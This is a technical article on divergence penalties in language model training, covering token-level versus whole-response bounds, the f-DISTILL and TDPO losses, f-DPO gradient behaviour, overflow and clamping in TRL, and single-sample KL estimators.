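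The bound is exact when the models differ at a single position. When they differ at many positions, its tightness depends on the kind of difference, which the per-token values don't reveal. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) gives two cases with independent positions. In both, the total variation at each of n positions is 1/n, so the token sum is exactly 1. In the first case, one model gives a certain token probability 1/n at every position and the other never writes it. If the token appears even once, the first model must have written the response, and the whole-response total variation stays above 0.63 however large n is. In the second case, as in the earlier comparison of 0.51 with 0.50, both models give "yes" a probability close to one half, and the whole-response total variation is at most 1/√n, or 0.1 at 100 tokens.

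So the token sum is a fair guide when the policy has picked up a habit that the reference lacks, but a poor one when it has slightly reweighted common words. A penalty based on the sum does not distinguish these cases. Kontorovich also proves that upper and lower bounds built only from the per-token distances must have a gap of order √n between them in the worst case. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) concludes that total variation "does not tensorise, even approximately".

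These results concern independent positions. Tokens in a language model's response depend on one another, but the triangle inequality still gives a crude lower bound on the whole-response total variation. The average token-level total variation at position t, with prefixes from the policy, equals the total variation between the policy's distribution over the first t tokens and that of a hybrid in which the policy writes the first t − 1 and the reference draws token t. Both distributions are within the whole-response total variation of the reference's distribution over the first t tokens, so the average at any position is at most twice the whole-response value. If these averages sum to 1 over 500 tokens, the whole-response total variation is between 0.001 and 1.

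### TaiLr, a training loss built on the bound

Ji and colleagues wanted a replacement for maximum likelihood, the standard way to train a model on text, which minimises the forward KL from the distribution of real text to the model. Here the distribution of real text is the reference. A penalty toward a reference model can use that model's full next-token distribution, but for real text this distribution is unknown, and the training data contains only one token that followed each prefix.

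The first step is to replace the unknown data distribution with one that puts all its probability on the observed token. The total variation between this one-hot distribution and the model's distribution is 1 − q, where q is the model's probability of the observed token. On average over the data, 1 − q is an upper bound on the true token-level total variation between the data distribution and the model's.

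Matching the real distribution does not minimize this second bound. Suppose that, after some prefix, real text continues with "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 40 per cent. A model that matches these frequencies has a true total variation of zero and an average 1 − q of 0.48. A model that always writes "yes" has a true total variation of 0.4 and an average 1 − q of 0.4. Minimizing the bound would therefore favour the second model.

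Ji and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of variance, since a single observed token says little when many continuations are plausible. They blend the one-hot distribution with the model's own, giving weight γ to the observed token and 1 − γ to the model. The resulting loss, TaiLr, is

−[q / (γ + (1 − γ)q)] · log q

where training treats the bracket as a constant weight. At γ = 0 the weight is 1 and the loss is ordinary maximum likelihood. At γ = 1 the gradient is that of 1 − q. In between, its gradient is the same as that of −log(γ + (1 − γ)q)/(1 − γ), so the loss discounts observed tokens whose probability under the model is much below γ.

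The best γ varied between tasks, from about 0.1 for German-to-English translation to about 10⁻⁵ for writing stories from a title. At γ = 10⁻⁵, a token with probability 0.001 keeps 99 per cent of its weight and one with probability 10⁻⁵ keeps half, so the loss is close to maximum likelihood with the least likely tokens discounted. On the story task, TaiLr scored 64.6 on Mauve, a measure of how closely generated text as a whole resembles human text, against 56.4 for maximum likelihood. The translation score (BLEU, which counts phrases shared with a human translation) rose from 34.3 to 35.1. These gains support ignoring surprising tokens in noisy data. They are weaker evidence about whole-response total variation, because the loss is related to it only through two bounds and a blend.

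When both models are available, as they are for a penalty, the one-hot step is unnecessary and the only remaining looseness comes from the first bound.

### Jensen–Shannon and the mixture at each step

The whole-response Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the mixture M(y|x) = ½π(y|x) + ½π0(y|x). It consists of two KL terms, and KL splits along the response, so Wen and colleagues could write it as an exact sum:

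JS(π, π0) = ½ Σₜ E over prefixes from π of KL(π(·|sₜ)‖M(·|sₜ)) + ½ Σₜ E over prefixes from π0 of KL(π0(·|sₜ)‖M(·|sₜ))

The subtle part is M(·|s), the mixture's next-token distribution. It is tempting to take the plain average of the two models' next-token distributions. But M tosses one coin per response, so each model counts according to how likely it is to have written the prefix. Dividing M's probability of the longer prefix by its probability of the shorter one, and using π(s) = w · π0(s), gives the weights:

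M(v|s) = [π(s)π(v|s) + π0(s)π0(v|s)] / [π(s) + π0(s)] = w/(1 + w) · π(v|s) + 1/(1 + w) · π0(v|s)

The plain average is correct only when w = 1, as it is before the first token.

Wen and colleagues presented their method, f-DISTILL, at a conference in 2023, and questions there led them to add a note to the preprint. In it, they give the correct mixture as a ratio of prefix probabilities and acknowledge that their code used the half-and-half average. They keep the average as an approximation that works well in practice, and add that the correct version would need stored probabilities for each step and run less efficiently. But the loss already needs both models' probabilities at every token, so the extra work is mainly a running sum of log-ratios along each response.

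How far apart are the two versions? Take the running example, where the policy gives "yes" 0.8 and the reference gives it 0.5, at a prefix with w = 9. The policy's responses reach that value after about eleven tokens on average. The correct mixture gives the policy a weight of 0.9 and puts 0.77 on "yes". The half-and-half mixture puts 0.65 on it. Nine visits in ten to this prefix come from the policy and one from the reference, so the average contribution per visit is

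- correct mixture: 0.9 · 0.0026 + 0.1 · 0.1724 = 0.020
- half-and-half mixture: 0.9 · 0.0542 + 0.1 · 0.0472 = 0.053

The half-and-half version charges about 2.7 times as much here, and the factor grows with w.

It is still a proper bound. Averaging the two next-token distributions at every step defines another distribution over whole responses, M′, which tosses a fresh coin before every token. The f-DISTILL code thus estimates ½KL(π‖M′) + ½KL(π0‖M′), and a line of algebra turns this into

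JS(π, π0) + KL(M‖M′)

The loss equals the whole-response Jensen–Shannon divergence plus the KL divergence from the one-coin mixture, which picks one of the two distributions for the whole response, to the many-coin mixture, which picks again at each token. The KL term cannot be negative, so the loss is an upper bound on the whole-response divergence. The loss can exceed log 2, the maximum of the true divergence.

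A slightly different substitute loses even this guarantee. Suppose a loss computes the full symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence, with both KL terms, at each prefix, and draws half the prefixes from each model. Let the policy open with "yes" 60 per cent of the time and the reference 40 per cent, with "no" as the only other opening. After "yes", the policy always produces the same second token, while the reference produces that token or one other with equal probability. After "no", the roles are reversed. The second token then adds 0.223 nats to the whole-response divergence but only 0.216 to the token-level sum, so the sum is not always an upper bound.

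Ding, Daskalakis and Feizi (2020), in *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs*, bound the divergence between two joint distributions whose variables have a known dependence structure. They group each variable with the ones it directly depends on, and compare the two distributions on each group. The joint Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most 1/ln 2 (about 1.44) times the sum of the group divergences. The factor is 2 for total variation and 1 for squared Hellinger distance. These bounds work well for a chain in which each variable depends only on the one before. In a language model, every token depends on all earlier ones, so the last group is the entire response. The sum then includes the joint divergence itself, which makes the bounds trivial.

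### What the f-DISTILL experiments found

Wen and colleagues distilled teachers of 200 to 400 million parameters into students of 50 to 150 million, so these results are of historical interest and are not a guide to current models. All students started from the same checkpoint, which had already been distilled by an older method. The scores measure overlap with human-written answers, and higher is better.

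| Loss | Descriptions of data records (BLEU-4) | News summaries (ROUGE-L) | English–Romanian translation (BLEU-4) | Dialogue (BLEU-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 45.60 | 32.55 | 20.68 | 9.95 |
| Forward KL, KL(teacher‖student) | 46.24 | 33.71 | 21.45 | 9.81 |
| Reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher) | 45.63 | 33.92 | 20.46 | 10.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon, half-and-half | 46.85 | 34.03 | 21.91 | 11.55 |
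| Total variation bound | 46.95 | 34.10 | 21.73 | 11.39 |
| Teacher | 48.56 | 37.18 | 25.82 | 11.67 |

The two symmetric losses rank first and second in every column. Their lead is large for dialogue but small for summaries, where reverse KL trails the best loss by 0.2 points. Each figure comes from a single run. Five annotators also rated 50 outputs per method on the data-description task and found less invented content with the total variation loss than with training on teacher-written sentences alone (1.45 against 1.67 on a scale of 1 to 5).

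The code used the average at each step, so the Jensen–Shannon row is evidence for the token-level bound, not for the exact whole-response divergence. The exact version might not have done as well, because it gives a student little correction once a response has clearly diverged.

Both symmetric losses need samples from the teacher and the student. Sampling from the teacher once before training, instead of in every epoch, more than doubled the training speed and left the scores almost unchanged. A penalty that needs reference prefixes can save time in the same way.

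### Chi-squared

For independent tokens, the sum of the per-token values is too small because it leaves out their products, which are never negative.

When tokens are dependent, the sequence-level chi-squared is the sum of the token-level values, each weighted by w² and averaged over reference prefixes, where w is the prefix's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The average of w² is at least 1, so if the token-level value is the same at every prefix, the unweighted sum is either too small or exactly right. The unweighted sum can be too large when the models differ mostly after prefixes that the policy has made rarer, where w² is small.

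Two tokens are enough to show both cases. Let the policy give "yes" 0.8 at the first position, against the reference's 0.5, and vary where the same difference recurs at the second:

| The second token differs | Whole response | Token sum, reference prefixes | Token sum, policy prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After either opening | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Only after "yes" | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Only after "no" | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

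In the last row, the policy has moved away from "no", so w² after "no" is only 0.16 and the second token adds 0.03 to the whole-response value. Both token sums are larger than the whole-response value. A loss that adds up token-level chi-squared values can therefore be larger or smaller than the whole-response penalty, depending on where in the text the differences fall.

### Forward KL along stored responses

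Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a dispreferred one y⁻, without a separate reward model. Its loss is −log σ(u), where σ is the logistic function and

u = β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π0(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π0(y⁻|x))]

DPO is derived from a reverse KL penalty on the whole response. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from a penalty on each token, and the resulting method, TDPO, has a forward KL in its loss.

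The steps are as follows. Let Q(s, v) be the average final reward if the model writes token v after prefix s and the reference writes the rest. At each prefix in the dataset, the policy should choose tokens with high Q, at a price of β · KL(π(·|s)‖π0(·|s)). The best next-token distribution is then

π*(v|s) = π0(v|s) · exp(Q(s, v)/β)/Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for Q gives β log(π*(v|s)/π0(v|s)) + β log Z(s). The advantage of a token is its Q minus the average Q of the tokens the reference would write. Taking this difference removes Z(s) and leaves

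β log(π*(v|s)/π0(v|s)) + β · KL(π0(·|s)‖π*(·|s))

The forward KL comes from averaging the log-ratio under the reference. Adding up the advantages along a response gives DPO's log-ratio plus β times what Zeng and colleagues call the sequential KL,

SeqKL(y) = Σₜ KL(π0(·|sₜ)‖π(·|sₜ))

where the prefixes sₜ are those of the one response y. The first version of the loss is −log σ(u − δ), with δ = β · [SeqKL(y⁻) − SeqKL(y⁺)].

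These prefixes come from the preference dataset. A whole-response forward KL needs prefixes sampled from the reference, so the sequential KL equals it on average only if the responses were sampled from the reference. In the dialogue experiments, Zeng and colleagues first fine-tuned the reference on the preferred responses, which brings those prefixes close to what the reference would generate, but no step does this for the dispreferred responses.

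The first version also does not penalise every departure from the reference. The two sequential KLs enter δ with opposite signs, so training can lower the loss by increasing the divergence along the preferred response. Zeng and colleagues point this out, and their second version stops the gradient through SeqKL(y⁺) and multiplies the difference by a factor α, usually 0.5. The δ term then directly pushes the model to reduce divergence only along dispreferred responses.

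Defining the penalty at the token level also changes the optimal policy. Suppose the reference is equally likely to write either of two tokens. The first leads to a certain reward of 0.5, and the second leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with even odds, depending on how the reference continues. Both have Q = 0.5, so the token-level optimum gives them equal probability. The optimal policy under the whole-response penalty gives the second token more probability, because that policy will also write the continuation and will make the good ending more likely. At β = 0.1, it makes the second token 74 times as likely as the first.

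On a set of human dialogue preferences, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy on preferences (%) | Entropy of responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4 | 3.20 |
| DPO with whole-response forward KL | 54.7 | 4.71 |
| TDPO, first version | 60.1 | 4.73 |
| TDPO, second version | 67.3 | 4.92 |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, and higher values go with more varied responses. The second row is the method of Wang and colleagues, whose penalty applies to whole responses. Its entropy almost equals that of the first TDPO version, so the higher diversity seems to come more from the forward direction of the KL than from working token by token. Only TDPO improves accuracy, but it changes both the prefixes and the form of the loss, so we cannot separate their effects from this comparison.

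### Choosing the divergence and the prefixes separately

Instead of starting from a whole-response divergence and approximating it, one can define the objective at the token level from the outset:

E over prompts x, and over responses y from p, of Σₜ ℓ(π(·|sₜ), π0(·|sₜ))

Here p is the source of the responses, and ℓ is any divergence between next-token distributions. Zucchet and Linderman formulate distillation this way, with the student as π and the teacher as π0. Both p and ℓ can then be chosen freely. The objective no longer approximates anything, so its bias relative to a whole-response divergence matters only if the purpose was to limit that divergence.

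If p gives every response some probability, all these objectives reach zero only when the models agree everywhere. A student that can copy its teacher perfectly should therefore learn the same distribution under any of them. The choice of objective matters when the student is too small to match the teacher, and it always matters for a penalty, because the reward pulls the policy away from the reference.

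A popular ℓ is the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an adjustable weight λ between 0 and 1:

JS_λ = λ · KL(π0‖m) + (1 − λ) · KL(π‖m), with m = λπ0 + (1 − λ)π

At λ = ½, JS_λ is the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence. As λ approaches 0, JS_λ/λ approaches the forward KL, and as λ approaches 1, JS_λ/(1 − λ) approaches the reverse KL. Because JS_λ is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1, implementations substitute the exact KLs at those values.

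Each token term of the whole-response Jensen–Shannon divergence is a JS_λ with λ = 1/(1 + w), so w = 9 gives λ = 0.1. In this exact split, λ changes over the course of the response, while a generalised loss keeps λ fixed.

The scale of JS_λ also varies with λ. When the two models are close, JS_λ is about λ(1 − λ) times either KL, which is a quarter at λ = ½ and about a tenth at λ = 0.1. This hardly matters in pure distillation, because the usual optimiser, Adam, largely cancels the overall scale of a loss. When the divergence is a penalty added to a reward, β has to be larger to compensate for the smaller scale.

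### What each choice did to entropy

Two studies from 2026 varied the divergence independently of the source of the prefixes. Both distilled Qwen3 models into the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same set of math problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a replication on different models would be.

Zucchet and Linderman found that the choice of divergence affected the student's entropy more than the source of prefixes did. Forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for all three teacher sizes and both sources of prefixes. Training on the student's own text gave somewhat higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but that effect was two to three times smaller. People who train on a student's own text usually use reverse KL, so either choice could have caused the resulting loss of diversity. In these runs, each with a single seed, reverse KL caused it.

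For forward KL there is a proof. A language model's last layer can multiply all its scores (logits) by a common factor. At an optimum, a small change in that factor leaves the loss unchanged, which forces the average logit under the student's distribution to equal the average under the teacher's, taken over all prefixes. The log-probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant at each prefix, so the student's average entropy equals its cross-entropy with the teacher:

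entropy of student = entropy of teacher + KL(teacher‖student)

On average, the student's entropy therefore exceeds its teacher's by exactly the divergence that remains after training. The argument holds for any fixed source of prefixes, but not when the objective includes a reward, because rescaling the logits also changes the reward. Reverse KL has no equivalent guarantee. In a small simulated model, it lowered entropy on easy tasks and raised it when the teacher was too hard to imitate, though the language-model runs never showed the increase on average.

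Zhao and colleagues, who found that student prefixes gave better accuracy than teacher prefixes, also compared forward and reverse KL. Reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.45 points over forward KL. The gain was 3.68 points when training used only the first 128 tokens of each response and 1.21 points with 4,096. With 4,096 tokens, entropy under reverse KL fell almost to zero and responses often ran on towards the length limit. In that setting, the student also solved a smaller share of problems at least once in several attempts, on average, than with forward KL.

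The low entropy also mattered when they trained the distilled students further with reinforcement learning. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher and long training, the student distilled by reverse KL on its own text fell from about 45 per cent accuracy on a standard mathematics test to about 36 during this training, while the one distilled by forward KL, also on its own text, rose from about 40 to about 45. A weighted sum of the two KLs avoided the collapse with little or no loss of accuracy, provided the forward KL had a large weight.

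The source of the prefixes mainly affected quality and the computation required. Student prefixes require generating new text throughout training. With teacher prefixes, a run can store the text and the teacher's outputs once, and in the short setting it reached a given accuracy sooner with equal computation.

Entropy can fall much further when the teacher is derived from the student. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees feedback on the task, so any diversity the student loses soon disappears from the teacher too. Zucchet and Linderman tested self-distillation with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on chemistry questions. Reverse KL made entropy collapse, while the default λ = ½ kept it stable. A whole-response derivation would have led to reverse KL, since the student generated the text. They also mention a self-distillation paper that reports using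 reverse KL, although its code uses forward KL, a mismatch much like the one in f-DISTILL.

### Leaving out most of the vocabulary

To save memory and computation, many implementations compare the two models on only the k tokens that one model ranks most probable at each prefix. This is a further substitute, and what it measures depends on how the implementation handles the probability of the remaining tokens.

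One option merges all the other tokens into a single outcome. Merging outcomes can never increase an f-divergence, so the result is a lower bound on the full token-level value. It still penalizes the policy for moving probability into or out of the merged outcome, but not for rearranging probability within it.

The other option rescales both distributions so that the probabilities of the k kept tokens add up to one. The resulting divergence can be larger or smaller than the full one, and it ignores how much probability the policy has moved outside the kept set. With k = 1 it is zero for any two models.

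In the chemistry experiments, the loss kept the student's own top k tokens. Entropy rose as k shrank when the loss lumped the remaining tokens together, and stayed roughly constant when it rescaled the kept probabilities. The simulated model showed the same pattern early in training, but the opposite pattern when the teacher chose the tokens.

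## Penalties computed from the probability of the whole response

For any single response, the whole-response ratio u = π(y|x)/π0(y|x) can be computed exactly, since log u is the sum of the token log-ratios. It can therefore be used directly in f or its derivative f′, without a token-level substitute. This method suits preference optimisation because each term of the loss involves two particular stored responses.

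### From the penalty to a loss on pairs

Wang and colleagues generalise DPO in this way and call the result f-DPO. They start from the whole-response objective for one prompt,

Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ_y π0(y|x) · f(π(y|x)/π0(y|x))

and add a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Now differentiate with respect to the probability of one response y. The reward contributes r(x, y). The penalty contributes β · f′(u), because the π0(y|x) in front cancels the 1/π0(y|x) that comes out of the ratio. At the optimum the derivative is zero, so

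r(x, y) = β · f′(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + λ

The constant λ depends on the prompt but is the same for every response to it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of pairwise choices, people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻). The constant drops out of the difference, which leaves the loss

−log σ(m), with m = β · [f′(u⁺) − f′(u⁻)]

For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1. The constant terms cancel, which gives the DPO loss. Using a different divergence changes only f′. The method needs no fresh samples and no choice of prefix distribution.

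The derivation assumes that the optimal policy gives every response some probability. If the optimum sets a response to zero, the equation for that response gains an extra term that does not cancel. Wang and colleagues therefore require f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero. Both KLs and Jensen–Shannon qualify, since their f′ falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so removing a response entirely is never optimal at any finite reward. Chi-squared does not qualify because its f′, 2(u − 1), is −2 at zero, so the optimal policy drops every response whose reward is more than 2β below λ. Total variation fails because its f′ takes only the values ½ and −½, which do not determine the size of the ratio.

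The mixture of chi-squared and KL mentioned earlier avoids the obstacle. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, whose derivative is u + log u. The logarithm keeps every ratio above zero, and their analysis works with any positive weight on it up to one. Their loss is DPO's with u + log u in place of log u. They also clip the margin m to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward.

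### A log-ratio of 15

Suppose the policy makes each token of a 300-token response about 5 per cent more probable than the reference does, an average log-ratio of 0.05. The log-ratio of the whole response is then 15, and u is e¹⁵, about 3.3 million. A second response of the same length has a log-ratio of −15. The table gives f′ for both, along with k(u) = u · f″(u), the rate at which f′ changes with the log-ratio.

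| Divergence | f′(u) | f′ at +15 | f′ at −15 | k at +15 | k at −15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | 16 | −14 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | −0.0000003 | −3.3 million | 0.0000003 | 3.3 million |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.69 | −14.3 | 0.0000003 | 1 |
| α-divergence, α = ½ | 2(1 − 1/√u) | 2.0 | −3,614 | 0.0006 | 1,808 |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | 6.5 million | −2.0 | 6.5 million | 0.0000006 |
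| Half chi-squared plus KL | u + log u | 3.3 million | −15 | 3.3 million | 1 |

(The Jensen–Shannon row uses the generator without the leading ½. The α-divergence is a family that runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.)

The column for k matters because the gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [k(u⁺) · ∇log π(y⁺|x) − k(u⁻) · ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

Under reverse KL, k is always 1. A pair has a strong influence while the model ranks it wrongly, and its influence fades as the margin grows, regardless of the individual ratios.

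Under Jensen–Shannon, k is 1/(1 + u), the probability that the reader in the coin-toss interpretation above assigns to the reference having written the response. Once a response's log-probability has risen by 15, f′ is nearly constant at log 2 and training barely changes the response's probability. This does no harm to a preferred response. But if a dispreferred response has also risen by 15, perhaps because it shares phrases with preferred ones, the loss does little to lower it again.

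The forward KL penalty is also nearly flat for responses whose probability has risen, and it is very steep for those whose probability has fallen. With β = 0.1 and log-ratios of −15 for the preferred response and −16 for the dispreferred one, the margin is 0.1 · (e¹⁶ − e¹⁵), or about 560,000, so the loss and its gradient are effectively zero. If the two log-ratios are swapped, the loss is about 560,000 and the gradient weight on the preferred response is nearly 900,000. DPO gives margins of 0.1 and −0.1 in the two cases. Most training code clips the norm of each batch's gradient, which keeps the weights from exploding in the second case, but that one pair still determines the direction of the whole update.

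In practice, a penalty's behaviour on responses that become less likely matters more. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the TRL library's documentation for preference optimisation, notes that DPO typically widens the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses by making the dispreferred ones less likely, rather than the preferred ones more likely. For responses that become less likely, Jensen–Shannon behaves almost exactly like reverse KL, while forward KL behaves worst.

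The results that Wang and colleagues report for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, trained on human preferences between dialogue responses, follow the same order:

| Divergence | Accuracy on preferences (%) | Entropy of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2 | 12.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8 | 12.85 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4 | 12.98 |
| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 |

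Guessing would score 50. They interpret the table as a tradeoff between accuracy and diversity. But the gradient weights suggest that the model trained with forward KL may have learned less from the pairs, which would also keep it diverse. Accuracy and entropy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In the two chi-squared rows, the problem occurs when a response's probability rises, and part of it is intended. Huang and colleagues show that, under their mixed penalty, no response's ratio at the optimum exceeds roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 11, which is a total log-ratio of 2.4, or 0.008 per token over 300 tokens. The corresponding limit for KL is e¹⁰, about 22,000. A ratio of 3.3 million is therefore far above what the mixed penalty allows at the optimum, and f′ should be huge there.

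Clipping the margin can remove the gradient from badly misranked pairs. With β = 0.1, log-ratios of 15 for the dispreferred response and 14 for the preferred one give a margin of about −207,000, which the clip replaces with −2. The clipped function is flat there, so the pair contributes no gradient. This does not affect Huang and colleagues' theory, which assumes that training finds the best policy in the class, but it can affect a model trained by gradient steps.

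Whole-response ratios also cause trouble when the penalty is part of the reward. Wang and colleagues tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with −β · f(u) added to each response's reward. Training was unstable with forward KL and Jensen–Shannon. They attribute this to the wide range of the penalty, which made it hard to train the value function, the network that predicts future reward. Their printed formula also doesn't match the divergence. PPO averages over the policy's responses, but D_f(π‖π0) averages f(u) over the reference's, so the penalty should be f(u)/u. For forward KL, −β · f(u) equals +β · log u, which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference. If the code followed the formula, that alone could explain the instability. Moving the penalty from the reward to a separate loss term worked better.

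### Long responses, overflow and clamping

The total log-ratio grows with length even when the change per token stays the same. Suppose the policy's log-probability has fallen by 0.05 on every token relative to the reference model, so the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. The preferred response has 300 tokens and the dispreferred one 200, so their log-ratios are −15 and −10. Under reverse KL with β = 0.1, the margin is −0.5, a moderate bias against the longer response. Under forward KL, the difference in length alone makes the margin about −325,000. If the preferred response were the shorter one, the margin would be about +325,000 and the loss would be effectively zero.

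For long enough responses, u overflows. The largest number in 32-bit floating point is about e^88.7, which u reaches after about 1,775 tokens if the drift is 0.05 per token. The bfloat16 format, TRL's default for training, has nearly the same range. The largest number in the older float16 format is 65,504, or about e^11.1, so u would overflow in the 300-token example.

TRL offers reverse KL (the default), forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergence, but not chi-squared or the mixture. Hugging Face's 2025 code caps exponents at 88.7228 for 32-bit numbers to prevent overflow. Without this cap, if both responses in a pair overflowed, the program would subtract infinity from infinity, giving an undefined value that can spread through the model's weights.

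The clamp prevents a crash, but it does not make the loss informative. Beyond the cap the exponential is flat, and so its gradient is zero. Under forward KL there are two bad cases:

- Both log-ratios are below −88.7. The two capped values cancel, the margin is zero, and the loss is log 2, exactly what an untrained model would get. The pair drops out of training.
- Only the preferred response is below −88.7. The loss is astronomically large, yet its gradient reaches only the dispreferred response and pushes that one down too. The preferred response, which ought to rise, gets no push.

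The clamp rarely takes effect, since TRL by default cuts the prompt and response together to 1,024 tokens, and reaching 88.7 within that length takes an average drift of at least 0.087 per token. For longer texts, the loss uses the ratio for the prefix that remains after the cut, not for the whole response. The flat regions and cliffs in the table begin at log-ratios of a few units, far below the cap. Lowering the cap to 5, for example, would bound the gradients, but it would also make f′ constant for every response beyond that point.

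Jensen–Shannon doesn't need the cap. Its f′ equals log 2 − log(1 + e^(−L)), where L is the log-ratio, and standard numerical libraries can evaluate the second term for any L without overflow.

Dividing by length is a more thorough fix. TRL includes a loss that normalises by the number of tokens, which Hugging Face describes as a remedy for length bias. If the division comes before f′, the log-ratio of 15 becomes 0.05 again and nothing can overflow. However, f′ then acts on the geometric mean of the token ratios, 1.05, instead of the whole-response ratio. For ratios this close to 1, all smooth divergences agree up to a scale factor, so choosing forward KL over reverse KL mostly amounts to choosing a different β. The normalised loss also treats a 30-token response with a total log-ratio of 1.5 and a 300-token response with a total of 15 as equally far from the reference.

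Another option in TRL down-weights or ignores the tokens in the longer response that extend past the length of the shorter one. If it ignores them, the loss compares two prefixes of equal length. This removes the 100-token difference in the example, but the log-ratios still grow with the length of the shorter response.

### Stored pairs say little about the rest

Even with exact arithmetic, the loss depends only on the difference between two values of f′, evaluated at the policy's ratios for the stored responses. Under DPO, a pair with log-ratios of 0.5 and −0.5 has the same loss as one with −100 and −101. If the pairs covered every possible response, the requirement that probabilities sum to one would fix the overall level of the log-ratios. A real dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the loss does not constrain which other responses gain the probability that the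 stored ones lose.

Huang and colleagues give a small example of this. One prompt has four possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5 (A), 0.05 (B), 0.05 (C) and 0.4 (D). A has reward ½ and D has reward 0. One of B and C has reward 1 and the other 0, and which is which can be learned only from data. A dataset of ten pairs sampled from the reference contains neither B nor C about 12 per cent of the time. Fitting may then lead to the wrong choice, such as C when B has reward 1.

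At β = 0.1, the DPO policy gives C a probability of 94 per cent. A's probability falls from 50 per cent to 6 per cent, and D's from 40 per cent to 0.03 per cent, so every response in the dataset becomes less probable. Huang and colleagues connect this to repeated reports that DPO lowers the probability of both preferred and dispreferred responses.

The problem does not show up in the loss. The log-ratios of A and D differ by 5, which is exactly right for their reward difference of ½. Another policy could have the same difference but give C no bonus, putting 99 per cent of its probability on A. The two policies have the same loss on every stored pair, but the reverse KL, KL(π‖π0), is 2.6 nats for the first and 0.65 for the second.

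Averaging f(u) over the stored responses would not reveal the difference either, even though they came from the reference, as the definition of an f-divergence requires. For the first policy, that average is about −0.15 nats, but a KL divergence cannot be negative. Nearly all of the true divergence comes from C, which is not in the data.

The mixed penalty reduces the error, because the fitted reward for C now produces only a limited ratio. On the same wrong reward, it gives C 26 per cent and A 72 per cent. The reduction comes from the shape of u + log u and does not require measuring the policy's divergence.

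The loss therefore needs something extra to control responses outside the dataset. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one method, SPO, which adds a KL term over the model's entire output distribution to the preference loss. TRL can instead weight each pair by the policy's length-normalised probabilities for the two responses. This shifts the emphasis towards text the policy might still write, but it cannot add responses that are missing from the dataset.

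Routine monitoring has the same problem. TRL logs the average of β · log u on the preferred responses and on the dispreferred ones, but neither average is a divergence. In the four-response example, both would be negative even though the policy's divergence from its reference is 2.6 nats. Measuring the divergence requires sampling new text from the policy, as the sample code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* does.

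## Estimating the size of a penalty from sampled responses

One can estimate the reverse KL, KL(π‖π0), by sampling responses from the policy, scoring each one with both models and averaging the log-ratios. The average converges to the true KL as the number of samples grows, but a training step uses only a few responses per prompt, and a single log-ratio can be far from the mean or even negative. Less noisy estimators work well on single tokens, but one of the most common fails badly on whole responses.

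### Three formulas for one sample

Let u = π(y)/π0(y) be the likelihood ratio of an outcome y that the policy has sampled, which may be a token or a whole response. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, the blog post behind the estimators in many training libraries, compares three formulas:

- k1 = log u
- k2 = ½(log u)²
- k3 = log u + (1/u − 1)

k1 is unbiased, because reverse KL is by definition the average of log u under the policy. It is negative whenever the policy samples something that it makes less likely than the reference does, so a small batch can give a negative estimate of a quantity that cannot be negative.

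k2 is never negative, but it is biased. Its average is close to the KL only when the models are close, for the same reason that all smooth f-divergences agree there.

k3 adds a correction to k1. The average of 1/u under the policy is Σ π(y) · π0(y)/π(y) = Σ π0(y) = 1, so 1/u − 1 averages to zero and k3 is unbiased too. The correction also offsets part of the noise. When u is small, log u is very negative and 1/u − 1 is large and positive. Amini and colleagues show that the covariance between the two is exactly −[KL(π‖π0) + KL(π0‖π)].

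Multiplying the correction by any constant λ leaves the mean unchanged. The λ that minimises the variance depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, so Schulman chose λ = 1. This guarantees that k3 is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x.

In the two-token example, where the policy gives "yes" 0.8 and the reference 0.5, the true KL of one token is 0.193 and the three formulas give:

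| Estimate | If the token is "yes" | If the token is "no" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.554 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

k2 has the smallest spread, but it is 11 per cent too low however many tokens the program samples.

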